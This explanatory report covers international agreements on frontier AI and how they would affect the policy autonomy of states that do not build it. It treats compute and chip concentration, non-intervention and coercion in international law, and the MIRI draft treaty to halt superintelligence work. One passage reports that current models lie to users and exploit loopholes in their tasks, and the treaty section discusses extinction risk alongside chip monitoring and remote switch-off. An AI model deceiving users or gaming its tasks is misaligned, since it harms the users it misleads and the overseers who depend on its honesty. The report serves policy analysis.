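# International agreements on frontier AI and the policy autonomy of states without it

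## Frontier states, other states and the kinds of agreement between them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write, program, translate and reason about science, while a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the leading general-purpose systems, but people everywhere use them and can be harmed by them. This mismatch has led to many proposals for international agreements, from shared principles to binding limits on development. Each would change how freely states that do not build frontier AI can set their own AI policies.

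### Which states are frontier states

A system that led the field in 2024 may be ordinary two years later, so *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for whichever general-purpose models are at or near the state of the art. Lawmakers need something they can measure. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model on which developers build other systems) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

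A frontier state is a state whose companies or agencies build such systems, today chiefly the United States and China. Any other state is a non-frontier state, whatever its size or wealth, so the term covers Germany and Japan as well as Malawi. The boundary is not entirely clear, since France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models. Using published estimates of training computation as of 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues put both companies below the Californian line and so count both countries as non-frontier states.

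"Middle power" is an even looser term, and scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition. In debates on AI it usually means a non-frontier state with enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to influence others, but writers include different countries. *Capability club*, a February 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Schwab and colleagues include Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. A claim about what "the middle powers" can do may therefore be true of Japan but not of Peru.

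### Chips, computing capacity and models

Making an advanced AI chip takes several companies, and at some steps one company has most of the world market. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), three companies each have a share of 80 per cent or more: ASML, in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits; TSMC, in Taiwan, which manufactures the leading chips; and Nvidia, in the United States, which designs them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Nvidia a lower share, over 60 per cent, but it measures all AI computing capacity, including chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Two of the three companies have their headquarters outside the United States and mainland China, so a place that builds no frontier models can still be home to a company that frontier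 developers need.

The United States is usually credited with 75 per cent of computing capacity, China with 15 per cent and the rest of the world with 10 per cent. The UN panel gives these figures for the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, the research organisation Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a matching estimate and presents the American and Chinese shares as shares of its own dataset, not of all the computers in the world.

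Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running page of results, includes a newer estimate, from an October 2026 tool that uses customs records to work out where AI chips went. By this estimate, 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world, nearly double the older figure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the older estimate covered the largest clusters and this one covers AI chips in general, so the difference does not show that the rest of the world is catching up. China's share is the most uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

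A data centre's location is only a partial guide to who controls it, because its owner may be a foreign company. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The gap in model counts between the two frontier states is a little smaller, and the gap between them and everyone else is about as large. The UN panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in all other countries produced 13 combined. Private companies accounted for 91 per cent of notable models. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so these numbers probably overstate the rest of the world's share of frontier models.

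The two frontier states, the United States and China, are far apart in AI hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. China is a frontier state much more because of its models and developers than because of its chips.

### Sovereignty and policy autonomy

Sovereignty is a state's legal independence and its legal authority over its own territory. Policy autonomy is the practical ability to choose, change and enforce its own rules, and even a fully sovereign state can have little of it.

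A state can be legally free to regulate frontier AI while the effect of its law depends on decisions made in other countries. Suppose a parliament bars companies from offering a highly capable model in the country until a national regulator has tested it. The parliament needs nobody's permission, and international law protects its choice by forbidding other states to coerce a state in matters it may decide freely. But suppose also that every model worth testing comes from an American or Chinese company, that the country's hospitals and banks run those models on a foreign company's cloud service, and that the chips in its few data centres can be imported only with a foreign export licence. If a developer refuses the test, the regulator can fine its local subsidiary, if it has one, or block the model, which would hurt the hospitals and banks first. The regulator also needs people who can test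 a frontier model, and the UN panel finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up.

Existing law is consistent with this picture but does not prove it. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the AI rules of nineteen such jurisdictions and the EU for provisions on risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions and incident reports. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found are in binding law, and none of the nineteen jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Dependence may explain some of this, but so may preference. ECFR points to Japan and India as governments that want light rules because they put innovation first, and a state that chooses not to regulate is still using its autonomy.

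Autonomy is a matter of degree, and no state is fully autonomous. The United States, for example, relies on a Taiwanese manufacturer for nearly all its leading AI chips.

### Three meanings of "sovereign AI"

Governments that worry about this dependence often say they want "sovereign AI". In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Daniel Stauffacher (2026) distinguishes three meanings of the phrase.

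Infrastructure sovereignty is national or regional control over computing capacity, data centres and cloud services. One example is the EU's AI Gigafactories, a €20 billion programme for sites that hold up to 100,000 advanced chips each. Capability sovereignty is the ambition to train models of frontier quality at home, which is roughly the aim of the Frontier AI Initiative that France and Germany announced in November 2025. Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on how companies deploy AI, what content it may produce and what happens to data.

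Stauffacher thinks that the infrastructure goal is compatible with international cooperation, that the race to train frontier models makes a state less willing to accept outside safety limits, and that separate national rules are the most direct cause of regulatory fragmentation. The goals also differ in what a state gets for its money. A national data centre full of Nvidia chips keeps data and operations at home but does not change how the state gets the next generation of chips. A state can pass strict rules without owning any infrastructure. It can achieve part of the capability goal more cheaply by using a model whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that training produces, because the developer cannot later take the model away from those who have downloaded it. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich published the training data and methods for their Apertus model as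 well as its weights.

Most governments are probably not seeking full self-sufficiency. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It suggests "AI agency" as a better name for the aim and defines this as a country's ability to carry out choices that suit its interests, which is close to policy autonomy.

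### Declarations, charters and treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A treaty binds the states that consent to it. States usually consent in two steps, first signing the treaty and later ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. In most treaties that use this process, only ratification is binding.

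A declaration normally records what governments intend or believe. A government that ignores one may lose trust, but it breaks no legal duty. The Bletchley Declaration, from the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, is an example. A charter can be legally binding or not. The Charter of the United Nations is a treaty, while the Charter of Paris for a New Europe, which European and North American leaders signed in 1990, is a political commitment. Readers can tell them apart by looking in the text for signs that the drafters meant to create obligations, such as clauses on ratification and entry into force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of 2024 has such clauses and is a treaty, but it is an exception among AI agreements. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the AI commitments that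 states negotiate with one another as soft law, meaning commitments without legal obligation.

A state that has not joined an agreement is a non-party, and under the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for it without its consent. This rule protects the state's sovereignty better than its autonomy. If the United States and China agreed to sell advanced chips only to states that accept certain safety rules, a non-party that did not accept the rules would have no obligations under the agreement but would still go without the chips.

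### FLOP and compute thresholds

Most proposals for binding rules use a compute threshold to define which systems they cover. This is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second is a different measure, used for the speed of a machine. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and Stauffacher proposes 10^26 to 10^27 for a treaty.

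An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them, the number the EU plans for its largest gigafactories, perform about 10^20. At full speed they would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or nearly twelve days. Real training runs use perhaps a third of the theoretical speed, so they would take about five weeks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past growth continues, the leading machine of 2030 will perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second. At full speed, that machine would reach 10^26 in less than an hour and a half.

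A threshold that today covers only a few American and Chinese companies could cover developers in many other states within some years if nobody revises it. It can also miss capable systems. Stanford HAI describes a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Stauffacher therefore wants periodic review and would add a test of what a model can do.

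### Who has joined the existing initiatives

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body to the United Nations Secretary-General, found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. These were the OECD and G20 AI principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. None of the seven was a treaty in force, and a state counted as party if it had endorsed the text or, in the Council of Europe case, taken part in the drafting.

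Participation differed sharply by region. In the UN's African group, 48 of 54 states had joined none of the agreements. The same was true of 44 of 54 states in the Asia and Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Eastern Europe had one such state and the Western group had none.

Seven countries, the members of the G7, had joined everything in the sample: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have done so, because the sample included a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of 118 countries that had joined nothing deserves more weight, but it also needs care. The hosts of Bletchley and Seoul chose whom to invite, so absence from those texts often means that a state was not invited and seldom that it objected. The advisory body also left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics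 and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, in which many of the 118 had taken part.

Later publications mostly repeat the number. The UN panel's report of July 2026 attributes it to the UN's trade and development body and says that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", which goes further than the original count. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also repeats it, and adds a narrower result from the Global Index for AI Safety 2025, that 6 of the 40 countries surveyed had signed all five of the main AI safety declarations and initiatives. Because this result measures full participation among only 40 countries, it cannot update a count of how many of 193 states were completely absent.

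In July 2026 the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. The 118 figure is still a fair measure of who had joined the selective initiatives by 2024, but it no longer describes who takes part in international discussions of AI.

### Five positions on what should come next

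Supporters of worldwide limits want every state to accept the same restrictions on dangerous AI development, because it could continue in any state that did not. A narrower proposal would put binding rules only on systems above a high threshold and leave the rest of AI policy to each government. Advocates of a UN process care most about who writes the rules and want all states to take part as equals. Opponents of global rules think states should govern AI through their own laws and the partnerships they choose, including those the United States offers. Others want non-frontier states to pool their money, computing capacity and markets first, because they expect little from any agreement until those states have something to bargain with.

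## What international law forbids one state to do to another's policy

The rule of non-intervention in international law forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other may decide freely. No government denies that the rule exists, but courts have enforced it mainly against states that used armed force or backed rebels. A frontier state that dislikes another country's AI law would more probably apply pressure through tariffs, export licences or access to models.

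### Sources of the rule

No article of the United Nations Charter deals in general terms with one state's interference in another's policy. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, so Malawi is the legal equal of the United States, although the permanent members' veto in the Security Council is a large exception. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force. Governments often cite Article 2(7) against foreign critics, but it restrains only the UN, which may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state.

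Article 2(7) has an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to peace. In 2004 the Security Council used Chapter VII to adopt Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. In principle it could do the same for dangerous AI. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could impose AI rules on objecting non-frontier states but not on either frontier state.

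Non-intervention is a rule of customary international law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The text that lawyers cite most is the *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation*, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970. It prohibits states from using "economic, political or any other type of measures" to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights, and it recognizes every state's right to choose its own political, economic, social and cultural system.

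A General Assembly declaration can be evidence of what states accept as law, though it is not binding in itself. The United States voted for a similar text in 1965 but called it a statement of political intention, not of law. It made no such reservation about the 1970 declaration, and the judges in the leading case on intervention counted this against the United States.

### Reserved domain and coercion

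Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the mining of its ports and American support for the contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow its government. In its 1986 judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually called *Nicaragua v. United States*, the Court found that a prohibited intervention must bear on a matter that the target state may decide freely, which lawyers call the reserved domain, and must use coercion. Arming and funding the contras met both conditions. A diplomat who only argues that a foreign law is a mistake also interferes in the reserved domain, in a loose sense, but does not breach the prohibition because there is no coercion.

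A law on who may offer a frontier model, and on what terms, normally belongs to the reserved domain, as does a decision to have no such law. When the United States complained that Nicaragua was building up too large an army, the International Court of Justice replied that no rule limits a state's armaments except rules the state has accepted. By the same reasoning, no general rule of international law limits how much computation a state may let a developer use for training.

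One possible exception comes from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the same Court held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A government that knew a developer's systems were attacking foreign hospitals, and did nothing, could hardly claim that its inaction fell within its reserved domain. It is much less clear whether this duty covers a government that only permits risky training, before anything has gone wrong. If it does, other states may press that government quite hard without intervening in its reserved domain; otherwise, they need its consent to a treaty first.

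### The economic claims in the Nicaragua case

Nicaragua also complained of economic pressure. The United States had stopped its aid, cut the import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and, on 1 May 1985, declared a general trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to systematic intervention. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in a single sentence, saying without giving reasons that it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of the rule against intervention.

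The embargo was still illegal, because it breached the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. Either side could end the treaty with a year's notice, but the United States gave notice and imposed the embargo on the same day. The Court held that a state may stop trading when it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to continue. The sugar cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, and ending aid, which is voluntary, could do so only in exceptional circumstances.

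Nicaragua got more protection from an old commercial treaty than from the general principle of non-intervention. A state that depends on foreign chips or models is in much the same position. If the supply stops, the principle gives it little to rely on, but a supply agreement with a notice period gives it a specific right.

### How consent changes the answer

The subjects within the reserved domain can change. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, gave an advisory opinion on French decrees that had given French nationality to some British subjects born in Tunisia and Morocco. Britain objected, and France answered that nationality was its own affair. The judges agreed that nationality belongs in principle to the reserved domain, but held that what the domain covers depends on how international relations develop. Because Britain was relying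 on treaties with France, they found that the dispute was no longer purely domestic.

Later that year the same court decided the *Wimbledon* case. Germany had refused to let the British steamer *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, because it wanted to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Germany argued in effect that it could not have signed away its right to be neutral. The judges held that the treaty bound Germany, and that making such a commitment does not surrender sovereignty because the power to make it is an attribute of sovereignty.

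The International Court of Justice took the same view of domestic politics in 1986, when it ruled that a state may bind itself by agreement even on how it holds elections. It found that Nicaragua had not done so, because the new government's promise to the Organization of American States to hold free elections was a political pledge and created no legal duty. Endorsing the Bletchley Declaration likewise does not take a government's AI policy out of its reserved domain.

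But a state that has accepted a binding AI agreement, say to license training runs above 10^26 operations, is no longer free to decide whether to license them. Pressure to make it comply would then not count as intervention, although it might break some other rule. It therefore matters exactly what the state promised and who may enforce the promise. In Nicaragua's case, the Court added that even if Nicaragua had made a binding pledge to the regional organisation, it would have been for that organisation to monitor the pledge, and the United States would not have been justified in using force.

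Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state without its consent. A non-party can expressly accept an obligation in writing (Article 35), and a treaty rule can bind states that never joined if it becomes customary law (Article 38). Custom usually requires broad and consistent practice, so an agreement between the United States and China alone would not quickly create it.

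Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles because the victors threatened to resume the war, but judges in 1923 still held it to the text. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention would now void a treaty obtained by such a threat, or by the use of force, if the threat or force violated the UN Charter. Article 51 removes all legal effect from consent obtained by coercing a state's representative, for example by threatening a negotiator's family.

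At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of developing states wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western states resisted, partly because almost any unequal bargain could then be open to challenge. The conference left the article as it was and condemned military, political and economic coercion in a declaration that is not part of the treaty. If a government joined an AI agreement only because it feared losing access to chips, its consent would therefore almost certainly be valid.

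### When economic pressure becomes coercion

*On Coercion in International Law* (2019) found that neither courts nor scholars had worked out what coercion means, more than thirty years after the Court called it the essence of unlawful intervention. The Netherlands has also stated that the definition has not yet fully crystallised, and Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, called the concept undertheorised.

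On the narrowest reading, coercion covers little beyond force, threats of force and support for armed groups. The Court's treatment of the sugar quota and the embargo favours this reading, and so does state practice. States routinely impose sanctions on one another and maintain that they are entitled to. Western governments have generally opposed General Assembly resolutions that treat economic pressure as unlawful intervention, and it is hard to argue that custom bans conduct that so many states openly continue.

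Supporters of a wider reading cite the 1970 text, which names economic measures first. They add that a ban on intervention would be nearly redundant if it covered only what the ban on force already covers, and Krass accepted at least that the rule must cover some acts short of force. Developing countries have argued for the wider reading for decades, and the American measures against Cuba have revived it. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal scholarship site, condemns the blockade of Cuba as unlawful coercion. The blockade began with a January 2026 executive order that authorised tariffs on third countries over their dealings with Cuba.

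The wider reading would probably not outlaw the sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. States are not free to invade their neighbours, so pressure to stop an invasion does not interfere with the reserved domain. But a government could not use this reasoning to defend sanctions against a lawful policy, such as a strict AI act.

Two tests fall between these positions. One treats economic pressure as coercion if the threatened measure would be illegal, for example because it would break a trade treaty. This test is fairly clear, but a dominant supplier can do great damage without breaking any treaty. Defenders of the second, broader test point to blackmail. It is lawful to reveal a true secret and lawful to ask someone for money, but in many countries it is a crime to threaten to reveal the secret in order to get the money.

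Another test for coercion is how severe the harm is. Germany has suggested, in discussing cyber operations, that coercion requires the target's will to be "manifestly bent". Under this test, the same tariff might be coercion against a small economy that sells most of its exports to the state imposing it, but hard bargaining against Japan. This test fits the rule's purpose better than the others do, but nobody has said how severe the harm must be, so a government cannot easily know in advance whether it is breaking the law.

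The EU has moved some way towards this second test. Its 2023 anti-coercion regulation defines economic coercion as a foreign state applying or threatening a measure affecting trade or investment in order to change a policy choice of the EU or a member state. When the European Commission proposed the regulation, it took the view that such conduct is unlawful under international law above a certain threshold. European governments had long resisted similar language from developing countries at the UN. The change makes the narrow reading harder for them to defend, though it does not settle the law.

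Besides threats that come with a demand, several governments recognise a second kind of coercion, in which one state deprives another of control over a decision without demanding anything. The standard example is changing the vote count in a foreign election, which the victim may not even know about. Britain and Australia describe coercion in terms of depriving a state of control over its own affairs. New Zealand does too, but requires that the deprivation be intentional. Their statements concern cyber operations, and no court has ruled on whether they apply to a supplier that withdraws a service.

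Without a definition, the safest prediction is probably still that an international court following the 1986 judgment would be unlikely to treat an ordinary tariff or a refusal to sell as intervention. The court would have reason to reconsider if a measure caused extreme harm and came with an express demand about domestic law.

### Lawful ways to lose autonomy

If most economic pressure is lawful, a state can lose a good deal of policy autonomy without anyone breaking the rule. In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four ways rulers compromise their states' freedom from outside authority.

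Krasner distinguishes four ways in which a state's autonomy can be limited, two of them voluntary. In a convention, a government accepts a standard whether or not others keep to it, as many have done with human rights treaties. In a contract, it accepts a limit in return for something, and the deal holds only if both sides keep to it, as when a country changes its budget to get a loan. The other two leave the weaker side worse off. In coercion, a stronger state threatens sanctions, and the target can either give in or refuse and bear them. In imposition, the target is too weak to refuse. Krasner's historical cases include the protections for religious minorities that the great powers demanded of new Balkan states in the nineteenth century, when those states needed recognition.

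Krasner uses "imposition" more narrowly than people do in debates on AI, where external imposition usually means getting another state to adopt or drop a policy by threat, condition or control of supply rather than by persuasion. This wider sense covers what Krasner calls coercion and imposition, and also some of what he calls contracts, such as a sale of chips on the condition that the buyer changes its law. His "coercion" is also wider than the legal term, because it includes sanctions that the International Court of Justice would have allowed in 1986.

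None of the four routes necessarily leaves a state worse off. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) distinguish sovereignty as a legal status from sovereignty as a practice, in which governments often depend on companies to carry out public functions. They note that EU members accept "sovereignty costs" when they share control of money and borders, but may gain capacity they would not have alone. A state with no one who can test a frontier model might similarly gain from an agreement that gave it access to shared tests.

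### Four hypothetical acts

The same four legal questions can be applied in order to each case below: is a state responsible for the act, does the act aim at a choice in the target's reserved domain, does it coerce, and does it break any other rule? The target is a non-frontier state in every case except the last, where a non-frontier state makes the rule.

A frontier state might threaten a 25 per cent tariff on a country's exports unless its parliament repeals a law requiring AI models to be tested before sale. The tariff is plainly an act of state. The testing law is in the reserved domain unless the country has promised otherwise. For instance, some trade agreements bar governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of sale, so a testing law that demanded it could be challenged on that point.

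The demand and the threat are both explicit, so the dispute is about whether the harm is severe enough to count as intervention. In 1986 the International Court of Justice did not find that a complete embargo was intervention, and an embargo is far more severe than a 25 per cent tariff. Under the severity test, the answer would depend on how much the country exports to the frontier state and whether it could sell elsewhere.

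The answer is firmer under trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to raise tariffs above agreed ceilings or treat one member worse than others, so a tariff like this would normally be illegal unless an exception, such as national security, applied. These rules may do little to restrain a powerful government. The World Trade Institute's *The Costs of Ignoring WTO Law* (2026) describes the United States' unilateral tariffs of 2025 as a breach of basic obligations and an outlier, since most states comply most of the time. A country that won its case could also wait a long time for a final ruling, because the WTO's appeal body lost its quorum in 2019.

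If a developer suddenly stops serving a country whose tax office, banks and hospitals all run on its model, whether the rule of non-intervention applies depends on who made the decision. The rule binds only states, so it does not apply if the company decided on its own. The country's remedies are then in its contracts and its own courts. If the developer's government ordered the cut-off, the order is an act of state and the rule can apply.

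Suppose the frontier state's government ordered the cut-off and demanded that the country drop its AI law. This would resemble the tariff case, but the harm would be faster and probably worse, making it one of the stronger candidates for coercion on the severity test. Without a demand, only the second kind of coercion could apply. The country would have to show that the cut-off took away its control of something like its tax system and, on New Zealand's view, that this was the purpose. The frontier state would answer that no state is obliged to keep trading unless a treaty requires it, which is a good answer under the 1986 judgment.

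The frontier state would have a much weaker defense if it had not only stopped supplying a service but also secretly disabled software already running on the country's own servers. Breaking into those systems may violate the country's sovereignty even without coercion. Australia has cited disruption of a state's financial system as an example of prohibited intervention. A country that runs downloaded models on its own machines is therefore in a better legal and practical position than one that rents access.

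Suppose a frontier state offers export licences for advanced chips to any country that adopts certain safety rules. The rules concern the buyer's reserved domain, but the offer may not be coercion, because a country that never had the chips is no worse off if it refuses. In Krasner's terms, such an arrangement is a contract.

A condition on chip sales works as a threat when a country has bought chips for years, built data centres around them and now learns that deliveries will stop unless it changes its law. Even so, the case for illegality is fairly weak, since the Court found no general duty to keep up trade or aid. WTO rules restrict export bans and licences, but governments justify controls on advanced chips on national security grounds, and members disagree about how far a panel may review that claim.

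The purpose of the condition probably also matters. Requiring the buyer to stop chips from being resold to smugglers is close to ordinary export control. Requiring it to repeal a copyright law or vote a certain way at the UN has nothing to do with how the chips are used, and would be harder to defend as anything but leverage. No court has drawn this distinction in applying the rule of non-intervention, but a negotiator for a non-frontier state would do well to insist on it.

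**A market-access rule for foreign developers.** A non-frontier state requires every developer, foreign or domestic, to pass a safety test before offering a highly capable model in the country. This is the easiest of the four cases. The state is regulating sales on its own territory, the rule applies to companies, not governments, and a developer that objects can choose not to sell there. The rule does not coerce the United States government, even if American companies dislike it and find it costly, and even if the United States says that it interferes with American industry.

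The state must still respect its trade commitments, which may require it to treat foreign and domestic developers alike. Its legal position is less certain if its test covers how a foreign developer trains models in its own country as well as the product, because two states then claim authority over the same conduct. If the state admits developers only from countries that have copied its AI law, it is putting pressure on other governments' choices through their companies, and the arguments about conditional chip sales also apply.

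The broadest version would penalise foreign companies for dealing with a disfavoured country. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog criticises the American measures on Cuba for pressing third states and private firms to comply with open-ended demands, whether or not those demands are lawful, and says that such pressure leads to overcompliance. Cloud providers and model developers could easily overcomply too. If a government threatened to punish them for serving certain customers in a country, some would probably leave the country altogether, and it would be difficult to prove that the government had ordered them to.

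### Who would decide

Even a state with a valid legal claim needs a court that can hear it. The United States refused to take part in the main phase of Nicaragua's case and, in October 1986, vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government. By then the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and the People's Republic of China has never given such an acceptance. To sue either country over pressure on its AI policy, a non-frontier state would need that country's consent or a treaty clause that sends disputes to the Court, like the one in the friendship treaty of 1956.

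## The case for worldwide limits that bind every state

Some researchers believe that one government's permissive AI policy could lead to the death of everyone in the world, and that no state should therefore be free to choose such a policy. The most detailed proposal based on this view is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Its fifteen draft treaty articles would halt work towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

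### Why one outsider would be enough

Developers train an AI system by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation. Companies cannot yet reliably stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody, including any regulator, knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that building one with present methods would plausibly lead to human extinction. That risk would be the same whichever country the developer worked in.

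The argument does not require governments to be certain of this. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent risk is far more than governments accept from nuclear power or any other dangerous industry.

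The next premise is that a halt among cautious states only moves the work elsewhere. Its proponents estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt in other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

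In a post defending the proposal, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes other ways outsiders could undo a halt. Researchers could move to a country that has not joined, and even a few might speed up its programme. A company in a member state could secretly place its work abroad. Firms outside the agreement, free of compliance costs, could undercut firms inside it, which would then lobby their governments to leave. A government that feared an outsider was about to succeed might abandon the halt and join the race.

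If all this is right, the limits must apply in every territory, and frontier training does not belong in any state's reserved domain. A government that lets a developer attempt superintelligence would be risking the lives of people in every other country, who have no vote there.

The case for binding every state depends mostly on the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and international instability, so people who doubt the extinction risk might still support it. But those dangers are a much weaker reason to bind every state. A country can address unemployment with its own laws, for example, even if its neighbours do nothing. One state's refusal to join is intolerable only if a single developer there could harm the whole world.

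### What the limits would cover

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The ceiling would stop the next American and Chinese models, and probably those of companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada.

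Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP, but training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would have to show the training code and data to a Coalition Technical Body and use only techniques on an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then each have to approve the run in writing. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a mid-sized Portuguese language model would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments. The technical body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology.

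Article V would require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. The 16-chip threshold comes from the training limits. Under realistic but favourable conditions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The 100,000 chips planned for one of the EU's largest gigafactories could reach 10^24 in under three hours, so annual inspections would be useless. Article VII provides for continuous monitoring by inspectors, cameras or devices on the chips, possibly including a way for the treaty's governing council to switch the chips off remotely. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them.

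At first, inspectors would have to do much of this monitoring in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that states could probably verify many such agreements given enough political will, but that most of the technical methods needed years of development. Physical access to data centres could often replace those methods. Such access makes an early agreement more feasible, but also more intrusive for the states that host the inspectors.

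The research rules would affect more of national life than the hardware rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip in about two and a half years to provide the same level of assurance. Article VIII therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish research that the technical body classed as prohibited. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the two countries could place auditors in high-risk organisations. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general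 AI abilities.

None of the fifteen articles sets rules on copyright, privacy in everyday AI services, or what a chatbot may say, so a non-frontier state would keep most of what Stauffacher calls regulatory sovereignty. But its data centres would operate under foreign supervision, and it would have to give up any plan to train a frontier model at home.

### What a non-frontier party would get

The coalition's governing body is an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. It appoints the head of the technical body, sets policy and the budget, and can veto the technical body's decisions. The council acts only by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect it might admit other states with great power or particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, home of ASML, could perhaps bargain for a seat, but a state without such leverage, such as Malawi, could not.

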